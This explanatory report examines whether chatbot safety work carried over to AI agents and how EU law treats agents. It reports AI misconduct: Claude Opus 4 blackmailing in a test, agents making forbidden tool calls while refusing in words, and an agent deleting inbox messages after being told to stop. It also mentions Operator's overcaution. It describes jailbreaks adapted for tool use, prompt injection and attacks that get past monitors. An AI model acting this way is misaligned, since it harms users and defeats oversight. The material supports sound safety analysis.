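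Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how carefully they read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The surveys' most useful finding is that these developers intervened about twice as often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) as because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Only 20% kept a log of the agent's actions or audited them.

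Chatbot users learn to check the answers they get, and programmers still do this when they review an agent's code. But this habit does not cover the main thing agents added, the ability to run commands. A command can leak a password without changing any of the code that programmers review.

### A model in place of the user

Anthropic responded by no longer relying on users to judge each action. In auto mode, Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. It sends shell commands, network requests and most other actions to a classifier, a second model that decides whether the user authorized them. The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from it so that they cannot sway it toward approval. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude has to look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in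 a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In early tests the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action.

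Many people were in the first of those situations. By about June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, usually one broad enough to let almost anything run. Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. People chose their own modes, so the gap may partly reflect different users or different work.

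OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on Codex and Claude Code. The attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19% of the time with full access and no reviewer, so automated approval seems to have prevented about two-thirds of them. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic's latest models fell for only 0.09% even without it, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. The test did not measure how Codex users supervise their agents. Half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed used Codex, but most used several agents, so their answers do not show how they supervised Codex in particular.

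Auto mode also weakens another safeguard. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and called these stops an important kind of oversight. According to the documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

### Learning or habit

This was arguably the gradual learning that iterative deployment promised. Programmers started by approving everything, found out which actions mattered, and moved their attention to the direction of the work. Many wanted this change, and in a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred agents to check in at key milestones. Anthropic also learned from real use that people were approving almost everything, and it built a safeguard that is not subject to fatigue.

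The timing better supports the less flattering explanation, that users got out of the habit of checking each step before anything reliable replaced that safeguard. Experienced users were already running over 40% of their sessions with full automatic approval a month before auto mode existed. Some of them may have used a sandbox to limit the damage. But the evidence suggests that programmers learned to supervise the quality of an agent's work much better than its risks.

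Watching and intervening also works only if the harm happens slowly enough for someone to stop it. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and did not stop when she told it to. Programmers have tests and saved versions to fall back on. In late October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, whose users often have neither.

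Better data could settle much of this. Anthropic could follow the same people from their first session instead of comparing beginners with veterans. It could record whether they interrupt harmful actions more often than harmless ones, and whether they do so before the harm is done. With users' consent, it could also insert harmless test prompts into real work. If people had learned to supervise, experienced users would catch more of these prompts than beginners.

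The change of default in August 2026 offers another test, because Enterprise customers kept Manual mode longer than everyone else. If serious accidents became rarer among the users who switched, but not among Enterprise customers over the same weeks, users' approvals had been stopping fewer of them than the classifier does. If accidents became more common among the users who switched, some people had still been reading the prompts.

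## Whether safety research on chatbots carried over to agents

The argument for releasing chatbots early works only if safety researchers, like users, learned from them and what they learned applies to agents. Refusal training had the best chance of carrying over, since it was the main safeguard in chatbots and developers had years to refine it. Prompt injection is a harder test, because it does little harm in a chatbot that reads only what its user types.

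### The same requests to chatbots and agents

In October 2024, the month Anthropic released computer use, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al.) introduced BrowserART, a test of 100 harmful tasks for an agent that controls a web browser, each with a matching request for a chatbot. For example, one chatbot request was to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number. The matching agent task was to write the email to a particular address. Most of the tasks ran on imitation websites, so nobody received the results.

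All eight models refused less often as browser agents than as chatbots, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4o went along with 12% of the requests as a chatbot and attempted 74% as an agent. The rate rose from 8% to 67% for GPT-4 Turbo, from 1% to 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 2% to only 11% for Claude 3 Opus.

Kumar and colleagues suggested two reasons for the drop in refusals. Developers mostly train refusals on short inputs, whereas an agent reads long web pages and a record of its own past actions. That training also probably included few examples of harmful browser tasks. As a simple test of the first reason, the researchers put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 complied more often, so length alone does not explain the drop, although an agent's input is also messier than an encyclopedia article.

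Some agents refused requests and then acted on them anyway. When researchers asked OpenAI's o1-mini to register an account with false details, it wrote three refusals, began filling in a fake name, and then wrote two more refusals. A chatbot that writes a refusal and stops has behaved safely because it can only produce text, but an agent must also not carry out the action.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), released the same month, is a broader test with 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, covering 11 types of harm such as fraud and harassment. An agent must use two to eight simulated tools to complete a task. For some of the tasks, the researchers also wrote similar requests that a chatbot could answer in words. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50.0% of the agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% of the chat requests and 88.6% of the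 agent tasks, and Claude 3 Opus refused 93.2% and 86.4%.

These drops are much smaller than those in BrowserART. Most of the Claude models' refusal training seems to have carried over, and differences in wording could account for some of the remaining gap. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the agent tasks, but no chat figure was reported for it, so it may not have refused much in chat either.

Attackers' methods carried over more easily. Andriushchenko and colleagues had written a jailbreak for chatbots, a prompt designed to get around refusals, and they changed it slightly to mention tools. With the modified prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate on the main agent test fell from 85.2% to 16.7%. In the smaller comparison, it refused 72.7% of chat requests but 29.5% of agent tasks under the same jailbreak. The jailbroken agents carried out harmful tasks about as competently as harmless ones.

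### Results from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers soon found the same gap elsewhere. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its underlying model had refused all of them in chat. It also reports that putting a model inside a coding agent made jailbreaks succeed 1.6 times as often on average.

Newer models still had the problem in February 2026. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces such as a drug company and a school. It measured how often a model made a tool call that the workplace's rules forbade, and how often it did so while refusing in its final written reply. With an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call while refusing in writing in 21% of runs. When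 the prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the models strictly. In most of the workplaces, any call to a tool that could reach sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that opened a file, saw that it held private records and declined to share them would count as having refused in words only. Cartagena and Teixeira doubted that such exploration explains the result, because the model had made exactly one forbidden call in 76% of the cases that remained under a safety-minded prompt. But exploration would also produce one forbidden call followed by a refusal. The figures show that models made tool calls they should have avoided, but are weaker evidence of how often anyone would have been harmed.

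Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Cartagena and Teixeira cautioned that this was mostly because Claude used no tools at all in 74% of its runs. When the models did use tools, all six broke the rules at similar rates. This caution is fair if Claude also avoids using tools when a request is legitimate. Otherwise, avoiding them was the right way to refuse.

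Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tried to find the point at which refusals decline. They gave AgentHarm requests to eight models that anyone can download, and changed the setting from chat to action one step at a time. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | Chat | Prompt describes an agent, but no tools | Tools available, model told to answer in words | Model told to use the tools |
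|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Refusals fell when the researchers gave the model tools, even though they had told it to reply in words, and fell again when they told it to act. The total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across all eight models. Refusal rates in chat also did little to predict how a model would rank once it had tools.

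The size of the drop depends heavily on the setup, so an agent's refusal rate means very little without the prompt used to measure it. In 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.9% of their agent tasks. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the same model refused only 9.6% of tasks from the same benchmark, but their prompt explicitly instructed it to carry out the request. The Llama models had also struggled in 2024 to write tool calls in the required format.

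Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had already refused in chat. When they gave five downloadable models tools and a version of the same request that named the tools, the models made an unsafe call in 10% to 52% of these cases. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Cartagena and Teixeira saw a similar effect in GPT-5.2, which avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with an ordinary prompt and 73% with a cautious one.

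### Why refusals did not carry over fully

If a sentence in the prompt can restore many of the refusals, the models probably had not lost the ability to recognize harm. Rodríguez and colleagues found support for this in the models' internal activity, which still showed whether a request was harmful after it moved from chat to tools. But the signal of harm had to be considerably stronger for a model to refuse to make a tool call than to refuse to answer in words.

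Gupta and colleagues found that a signal associated with refusal became weaker in four of their five models when tools were present. Artificially restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker signal is therefore part of the explanation, but restoring it is a crude remedy because it would also interfere with useful work.

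The most direct account by a developer is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which examines the company's agentic misalignment test. In this test, a model working as an agent can resort to blackmail to get its way, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic considered whether its training was accidentally rewarding bad behaviour, but concluded that the tendency came from the model's original training on large amounts of text and that safety training had failed to remove it. The "vast majority" of Claude 4's alignment training used ordinary chat data with no tools. Anthropic wrote that this had been enough for models used mostly in chat, but not for agents.

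This test measures what a model does on its own initiative, not whether it refuses a harmful user, so it does not directly explain the refusal results. But it confirms that at least one leading company's safety training contained too few agent tasks, as Kumar and colleagues suspected. Claude Opus 4 came out seven months after Anthropic's first computer-using model, so Anthropic had released agents while most of its alignment training still came from chat.

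However, some evidence shows that refusals learned in text can carry over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes an experiment that used only text to train small models to refuse harmful requests, then gave them tools. Harmful tool use fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and these models still did the harmless tasks in the test. The method failed with three other models. One produced broken output, and two stopped using tools even when they should have used them. The experiment trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the results.

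Anthropic's remedy supports the same view. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training a model on good responses to situations resembling the company's blackmail test reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses reduced it to 3%. A small set of chats in which Claude advises people facing moral dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times larger that imitated the test. The chats seem to have worked because they taught the model reasons it could apply in an unfamiliar setting, whereas much of the earlier chat training had taught it what to say.

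*Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. By then Anthropic had studied how to get models to pass it, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than good behaviour in situations nobody had prepared for. Anthropic says results on its broader assessment improved too.

OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful tasks before releasing the agent in January 2025. It reported that Operator refused 97% of requests involving new kinds of harm, such as buying illegal goods, and did at least as well as GPT-4o on most of the safety tests designed for ChatGPT. These are the company's own tests, and Operator's general overcaution would have raised its score. Still, GPT-4o, the model Operator was built on, had attempted 74% of harmful browser tasks in a different test three months earlier. A developer that trains a model for agent tasks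 can apparently fix much of the refusal problem fairly quickly, at least when users make harmful requests directly.

### Why prompt injection is different

Training a model against harmful requests is easier than training it against prompt injection, because a harmful request is usually suspicious in itself. In a prompt injection attack, the user wants something harmless and the dangerous instruction comes from somewhere else.

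Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A well-written program sends a database its command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the database will not run the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has only one channel. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single sequence of tokens, and uses all of them to work out what to write next. Developers can mark where the web page begins and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them, whereas separate channels prevent the database from running the name at all.

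A model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because people ask agents to follow recipes, answer the questions in an email or set up a program from its manual. The model has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker can make a malicious instruction look like one of them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of restaurant reviews, and one review contains a hidden instruction to praise a particular restaurant. A chatbot that follows the instruction gives the user bad advice. An agent with access to the user's email could follow a hidden instruction to send private messages to a stranger. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but the agent can act on it. Anthropic has pointed out that a browser agent gives attackers many actions to exploit, including filling in forms and downloading files.

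### From the naming of the problem to Operator

Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. ChatGPT came out eleven weeks later, so researchers knew about the problem throughout the adaptation period. OpenAI's testers ran into it again before the company launched plugins in March 2023.

Prompt injection complicates both sides of the argument about early release. People discovered it without ChatGPT, so its discovery is not a benefit of releasing chatbots. The chat-only stage did give developers a chance to work on a known problem before it became dangerous, but they did not solve it. More than two years after Willison named prompt injection, worries about it reportedly held up Operator.

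OpenAI then published some of the first detailed figures on attacks against a commercial agent, Operator. The company collected 31 attack scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Without protection, 62% of them worked on Operator's model. Instructions in the prompt reduced this to 47%, and 23% worked on the final model. OpenAI reviewed the failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

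Operator's separate monitor caught 76 of 77 attempted attacks from OpenAI's testing and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. After testers discovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

That quick repair shows why it is useful to have a monitor that developers can change without retraining the agent. But the 99% figure doesn't show how well the monitor would catch new kinds of attack. The monitor had missed about a fifth of the attempts until someone at OpenAI saw what they looked like, and a real attacker will not show OpenAI a new method before using it.

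### Limiting the agent instead of the model

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a design that does not depend on the model resisting an attack. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against fixed rules before each action.

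For example, a user might ask an agent to send a document to the address Bob gave in his last email. The first model writes a program with three steps: find the email, extract the address, and send the document. The second model extracts the address. If Bob's email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the agent doesn't delete them, because the program has no deletion step and the second model cannot add one. The email could still contain a false address, but the software records that the address came from an email, so a rule can block the action or require the user to approve it.

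This restores the separation that databases have and resembles OpenAI's fetch-only browser of March 2023. But someone has to write the rules, and the design suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. If a user asks an agent to read an inbox and do whatever the messages require, the messages have to influence the plan. People most want agents for tasks like this, which Altman warned about when he launched ChatGPT agent.

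The alternative is to keep improving models and monitors, but good results from that approach need to be read with caution, because a defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may do little against a person who keeps trying. In late 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

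Blocking an action also works better than expecting a model to be deterred. Cartagena and Teixeira ran some of their tests with software that stopped forbidden calls. The models attempted these calls about as often as they did without the software, but the rate at which private data reached their replies fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Success rates in 2026

The newer figures also show that attacks succeed more often when they are repeated. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With ten attempts the rate was 33.6%, and with a hundred it was 63%. Some rivals reached 92%. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same independent chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have worked 99%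 of the time. The actual rate of 63% suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, which is mildly encouraging.

The same model can also be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, even after 200 attempts. But when the model operated a computer through the screen without additional safeguards, VentureBeat reported, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts.

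Progress after that was fast. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview on the computer-use test, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. No attack succeeded against it in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Opus 5 had improved more on prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety.

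The headline's "may" is appropriate. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, and attackers have only begun to study Opus 5. Attackers can also make far more than 15 attempts, because very large numbers of people use these agents. Still, a rate this low makes attacks harder, and it would have seemed unlikely a year earlier.

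Other developers have published less than Anthropic. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, mostly with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks on connected apps such as email. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. Meta used AgentDojo, an academic test with 97 tasks. Given the late-2025 study, a score against known attacks offers little reassurance. Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test of Codex and Claude Code, one of the few direct comparisons between developers.

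In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be completely solved, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 does not disprove this, because OpenAI was talking about a complete solution. A company deciding whether to connect an agent to its customer records still has to assume that some attack will eventually work, and limit what the agent could do if one does.

### What researchers had ready for agents

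Chatbot research supplied most of the safety methods used on agents. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, became the standard way to make chatbots helpful and harmless. Developers used the same technique for agents once they had suitable examples. Red teams moved from attacking chatbots to attacking agents, and developers screen for dangerous actions with classifiers similar to those used on conversations.

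Classifiers of this kind account for much of the progress on prompt injection. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each scenario. Of the attacks Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded when its training was the only defense. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%, which was lower than the rate for Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

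Training on written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI a model specification, may be the most useful chatbot safety method to carry over to agents. A principle against helping people commit fraud covers both writing a phishing email and collecting the addresses, while a rule against writing the email covers only the first, provided the model reasons from the principle before acting. Andriushchenko and colleagues found some evidence in 2024 that such reasoning helps. When they told models to explain their plan before using tools, without mentioning safety, GPT-4o's refusals on AgentHarm rose from 48.9% to 61.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85.2% to 93.2%.

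Researchers built tests for agents just in time to be useful. An early one, ToolEmu, appeared in 2023 and tested for accidents rather than malicious use. AgentDojo followed in 2024, and BrowserART and AgentHarm came out in the same month as Anthropic's first computer-using agent. Developers could therefore have known about the refusal gap before they sold agents widely, and Kumar and colleagues say they told the companies about their results before publishing. By February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a separate chapter on agent safety, with sections on malicious use and prompt injection.

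### How much of the work was about agents

Nobody has counted all the safety research of these years, but the available evidence suggests that agents received a small share until 2025. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, nearly all of which tested text, and none of which scored a model's written refusals together with its tool calls. Anthropic's account of Claude 4 suggests that training also focused little on agents. Cost does not explain the neglect of agent tests, at least recently, since Cartagena and Teixeira, who are independent researchers, spent about $120 on more than 17,000 runs.

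Developers had a reasonable excuse for focusing on chatbot safety in 2023, when agents barely worked and chatbots had hundreds of millions of users who needed protection. It is hard to train a model to refuse tasks that it could not have completed anyway. But this is also an argument against relying on a chatbot stage, because much of the work on agents could not begin until that stage was nearly over.

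The record on prompt injection fits this explanation. The problem was named almost three years before Anthropic previewed its browser extension in August 2025, yet about one in nine attacks still got through the preview's defences. Eleven months later, Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. The tests differed and the models had improved in other ways, but developers seem to have learned far more about the problem from protecting agents than from chatbots. This seems to strengthen Anthropic's case for releasing weak agents early and weaken the case for chatbots as preparation.

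## The EU AI Act and other rules written between chatbots and agents

In 2023, OpenAI argued that gradual release would give people time to, among other things, put regulation in place. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. With that head start, the EU was the legislature most likely to have rules ready for agents.

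### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 postponement

The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and left most others alone. This suits a program that does one job but is awkward for a language model, which has no particular use until somebody chooses one.

During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The chapter regulates models by what they can do. Companies that offer the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers those models pose.

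The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 82 days before Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. But its rules take effect in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties, or demand access to the most advanced models, until 2 August 2026. The unit that would evaluate those models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

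Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on the same day, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. Duties for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

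The delay came from late technical standards, not from agents. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards companies would follow to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. It is reasonable to wait to enforce detailed duties until companies know how to meet them. But the standards bodies got the request six months after ChatGPT's launch, and they worked through the chat-only stage and the first two years of computer-using agents without finishing.

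### How far the Act reaches agents

The Act does not mention agents as a category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says it doesn't need to, because an agent normally contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply to it. The Commission added that its thinking on agents was "only preliminary".

The rules for models cover agents fairly well. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. It also oversaw a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, that explains how developers can meet their duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the code requires developers to test a model with tools and a scaffold, over sequences of actions as well as on single questions. Developers must always consider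 four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or not release it. The code's drafters worked while the first computer-using agents were coming out, which may be why it deals with agents much more directly than the Act does.

However, these rules are about disasters and, like Anthropic's ASL grades, have little to do with an agent that deletes the wrong files or emails the wrong person. For ordinary mistakes, the Act relies on its high-risk rules, which cover an agent only if its purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the question for a developer is what customers will use the agent for and which uses the developer could reasonably foresee. Customers could foreseeably use a general-purpose agent for nearly anything.

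Even where the high-risk rules apply, they fit agents badly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act was written on the assumption that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. But an agent's risks depend on which tools and accounts its user connects. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to state how accurate they are. That requirement suits a credit-scoring model, whose predictions can be checked against actual defaults, better than it suits an agent.

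The main example is Claude running an office vending machine. In Anthropic's first trial, it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. It is hard to express that performance as an accuracy percentage. The accuracy rule would not apply anyway, because running a vending machine is not on the high-risk list.

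### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a company gives a general-purpose agent 400 job applications and tells it to rank the applicants, invite the best ten to interview and reject the rest. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to classify such systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that under these guidelines, a tool that scores, ranks or shortlists candidates is high-risk.

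Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) lists two tasks that can qualify for an exemption, extracting information from CVs and scheduling interviews, though the provider must still register the system. Ranking people goes well beyond either task. Splitting the job among several agents probably wouldn't help the company, because the European Commission's draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

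Having a recruiter approve every rejection would not exempt the system either, because under the draft guidelines a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person takes part in its decisions. This seems wise, since programmers readily approve an agent's requests, and a recruiter who has to confirm 390 rejections is in much the same position as a programmer answering the fiftieth permission prompt.

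The harder question is who must comply. The Act puts most duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and lighter ones on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leads to two different answers here:

- If the developer markets its agent for all kinds of office work and does not consistently rule out recruitment, then recruitment counts as one of the agent's purposes, and the developer is the provider. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.
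- If the developer has clearly excluded high-risk uses everywhere, the company that uses the agent for hiring has changed its purpose and becomes the provider itself. It must then assess the risks, write the technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the law and register it, even if it has never written a line of code.

The Omnibus requires the original developer to give a company in the second position documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note an exception for developers that have clearly specified that nobody should adapt their system for high-risk use. A developer that has excluded such uses thoroughly enough to avoid being the provider will usually qualify for the exception. The hiring company would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out. This is a strong reason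 not to use a general-purpose agent for hiring, which may be what lawmakers want, but a small company could easily end up in this position without noticing.

The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not bind the courts. The duties do not start until December 2027. Until then, an applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects must rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. Developers update agents so often that the exemption may not last long for any agent.

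### An agent that goes shopping

Buying groceries is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. For a shopping agent, the Act adds little beyond a ban on harmful manipulation and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission addressed this gap when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, almost 22 months after OpenAI released Operator. PYMNTS's *EU Targets AI Shopping Agents in Digital Consumer Overhaul* described the proposal as extending EU policy from AI models to what happens when automated systems place orders.

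According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), people using a shopping agent for the first time would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. A user might let the agent spend up to €50 without asking. If the agent then found a €30 coffee grinder in a shop that pays the agent's developer a commission, it would have to disclose the commission and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the user had chosen. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act without confirmation more often than one funded by commissions.

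In 2023, OpenAI recommended user approval for high-stakes actions. The proposal would make approval a legal duty. This might work better for shoppers than for programmers, because a shopper may see a few requests a week, each with a price, and has a reason to read them. Shoppers who turn confirmation off will be protected only by the rule on commissions.

The proposal leaves out two problems that developers had known about for years. One is who should pay for a mistake like the unwanted plane ticket in OpenAI's white paper. This is left to national law, so the answer could differ among 27 countries. The other is prompt injection. For example, a shop could hide instructions to the agent on a product page. The proposal bans interfaces that deceive consumers but, as William Fry observes, does not address shops that manipulate the agent, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover this. The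 Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text, so they can still fix both gaps. The rules would apply only a year after entering into force.

Courts have had to apply old laws to agents, one dispute at a time, without waiting for new ones. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directed the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems.

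### What developers disclose about their agents

Regulators and customers can't judge an agent's safety if its developer publishes nothing about it. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first public database of deployed agents. It found plenty of information on what the agents could do but little on their safety.

The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results and protections against misuse, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests. There was no public information about outside testing for 23 agents, and the Index documents such testing for only three. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's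 report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent and not only the model inside it: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

These figures show how little outsiders can check. They do not measure how much testing took place, because a developer may test an agent and keep the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies made substantive comments. The two editions used different criteria for including agents, so comparing their totals does not show whether disclosure has improved.

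The missing information matters because most of these companies build on another company's model, usually GPT, Claude or Gemini. The model's developer may have tested it thoroughly, but the agent's developer adds the tools, permissions and approval steps later, so two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they do without asking for approval. Perplexity's Comet, for example, ran without approval steps once a user had started it, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it.

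For 21 of the 30 agents, they also found no documented policy of disclosing by default that the system was an AI. Six were set up to look like an ordinary person's browser to the websites they visited. In August 2026 the EU began requiring that people be told when they are interacting with AI, so the next edition could show whether the law has changed these practices. The Commission published its guidelines on this duty on 12 November, more than three months after it took effect. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that, under any guidelines, the people most responsible for fraud are the least likely to label their work.

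### Safety institutes and laws in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test advanced models, often before release, but they depend on developers' cooperation and cannot block a launch.

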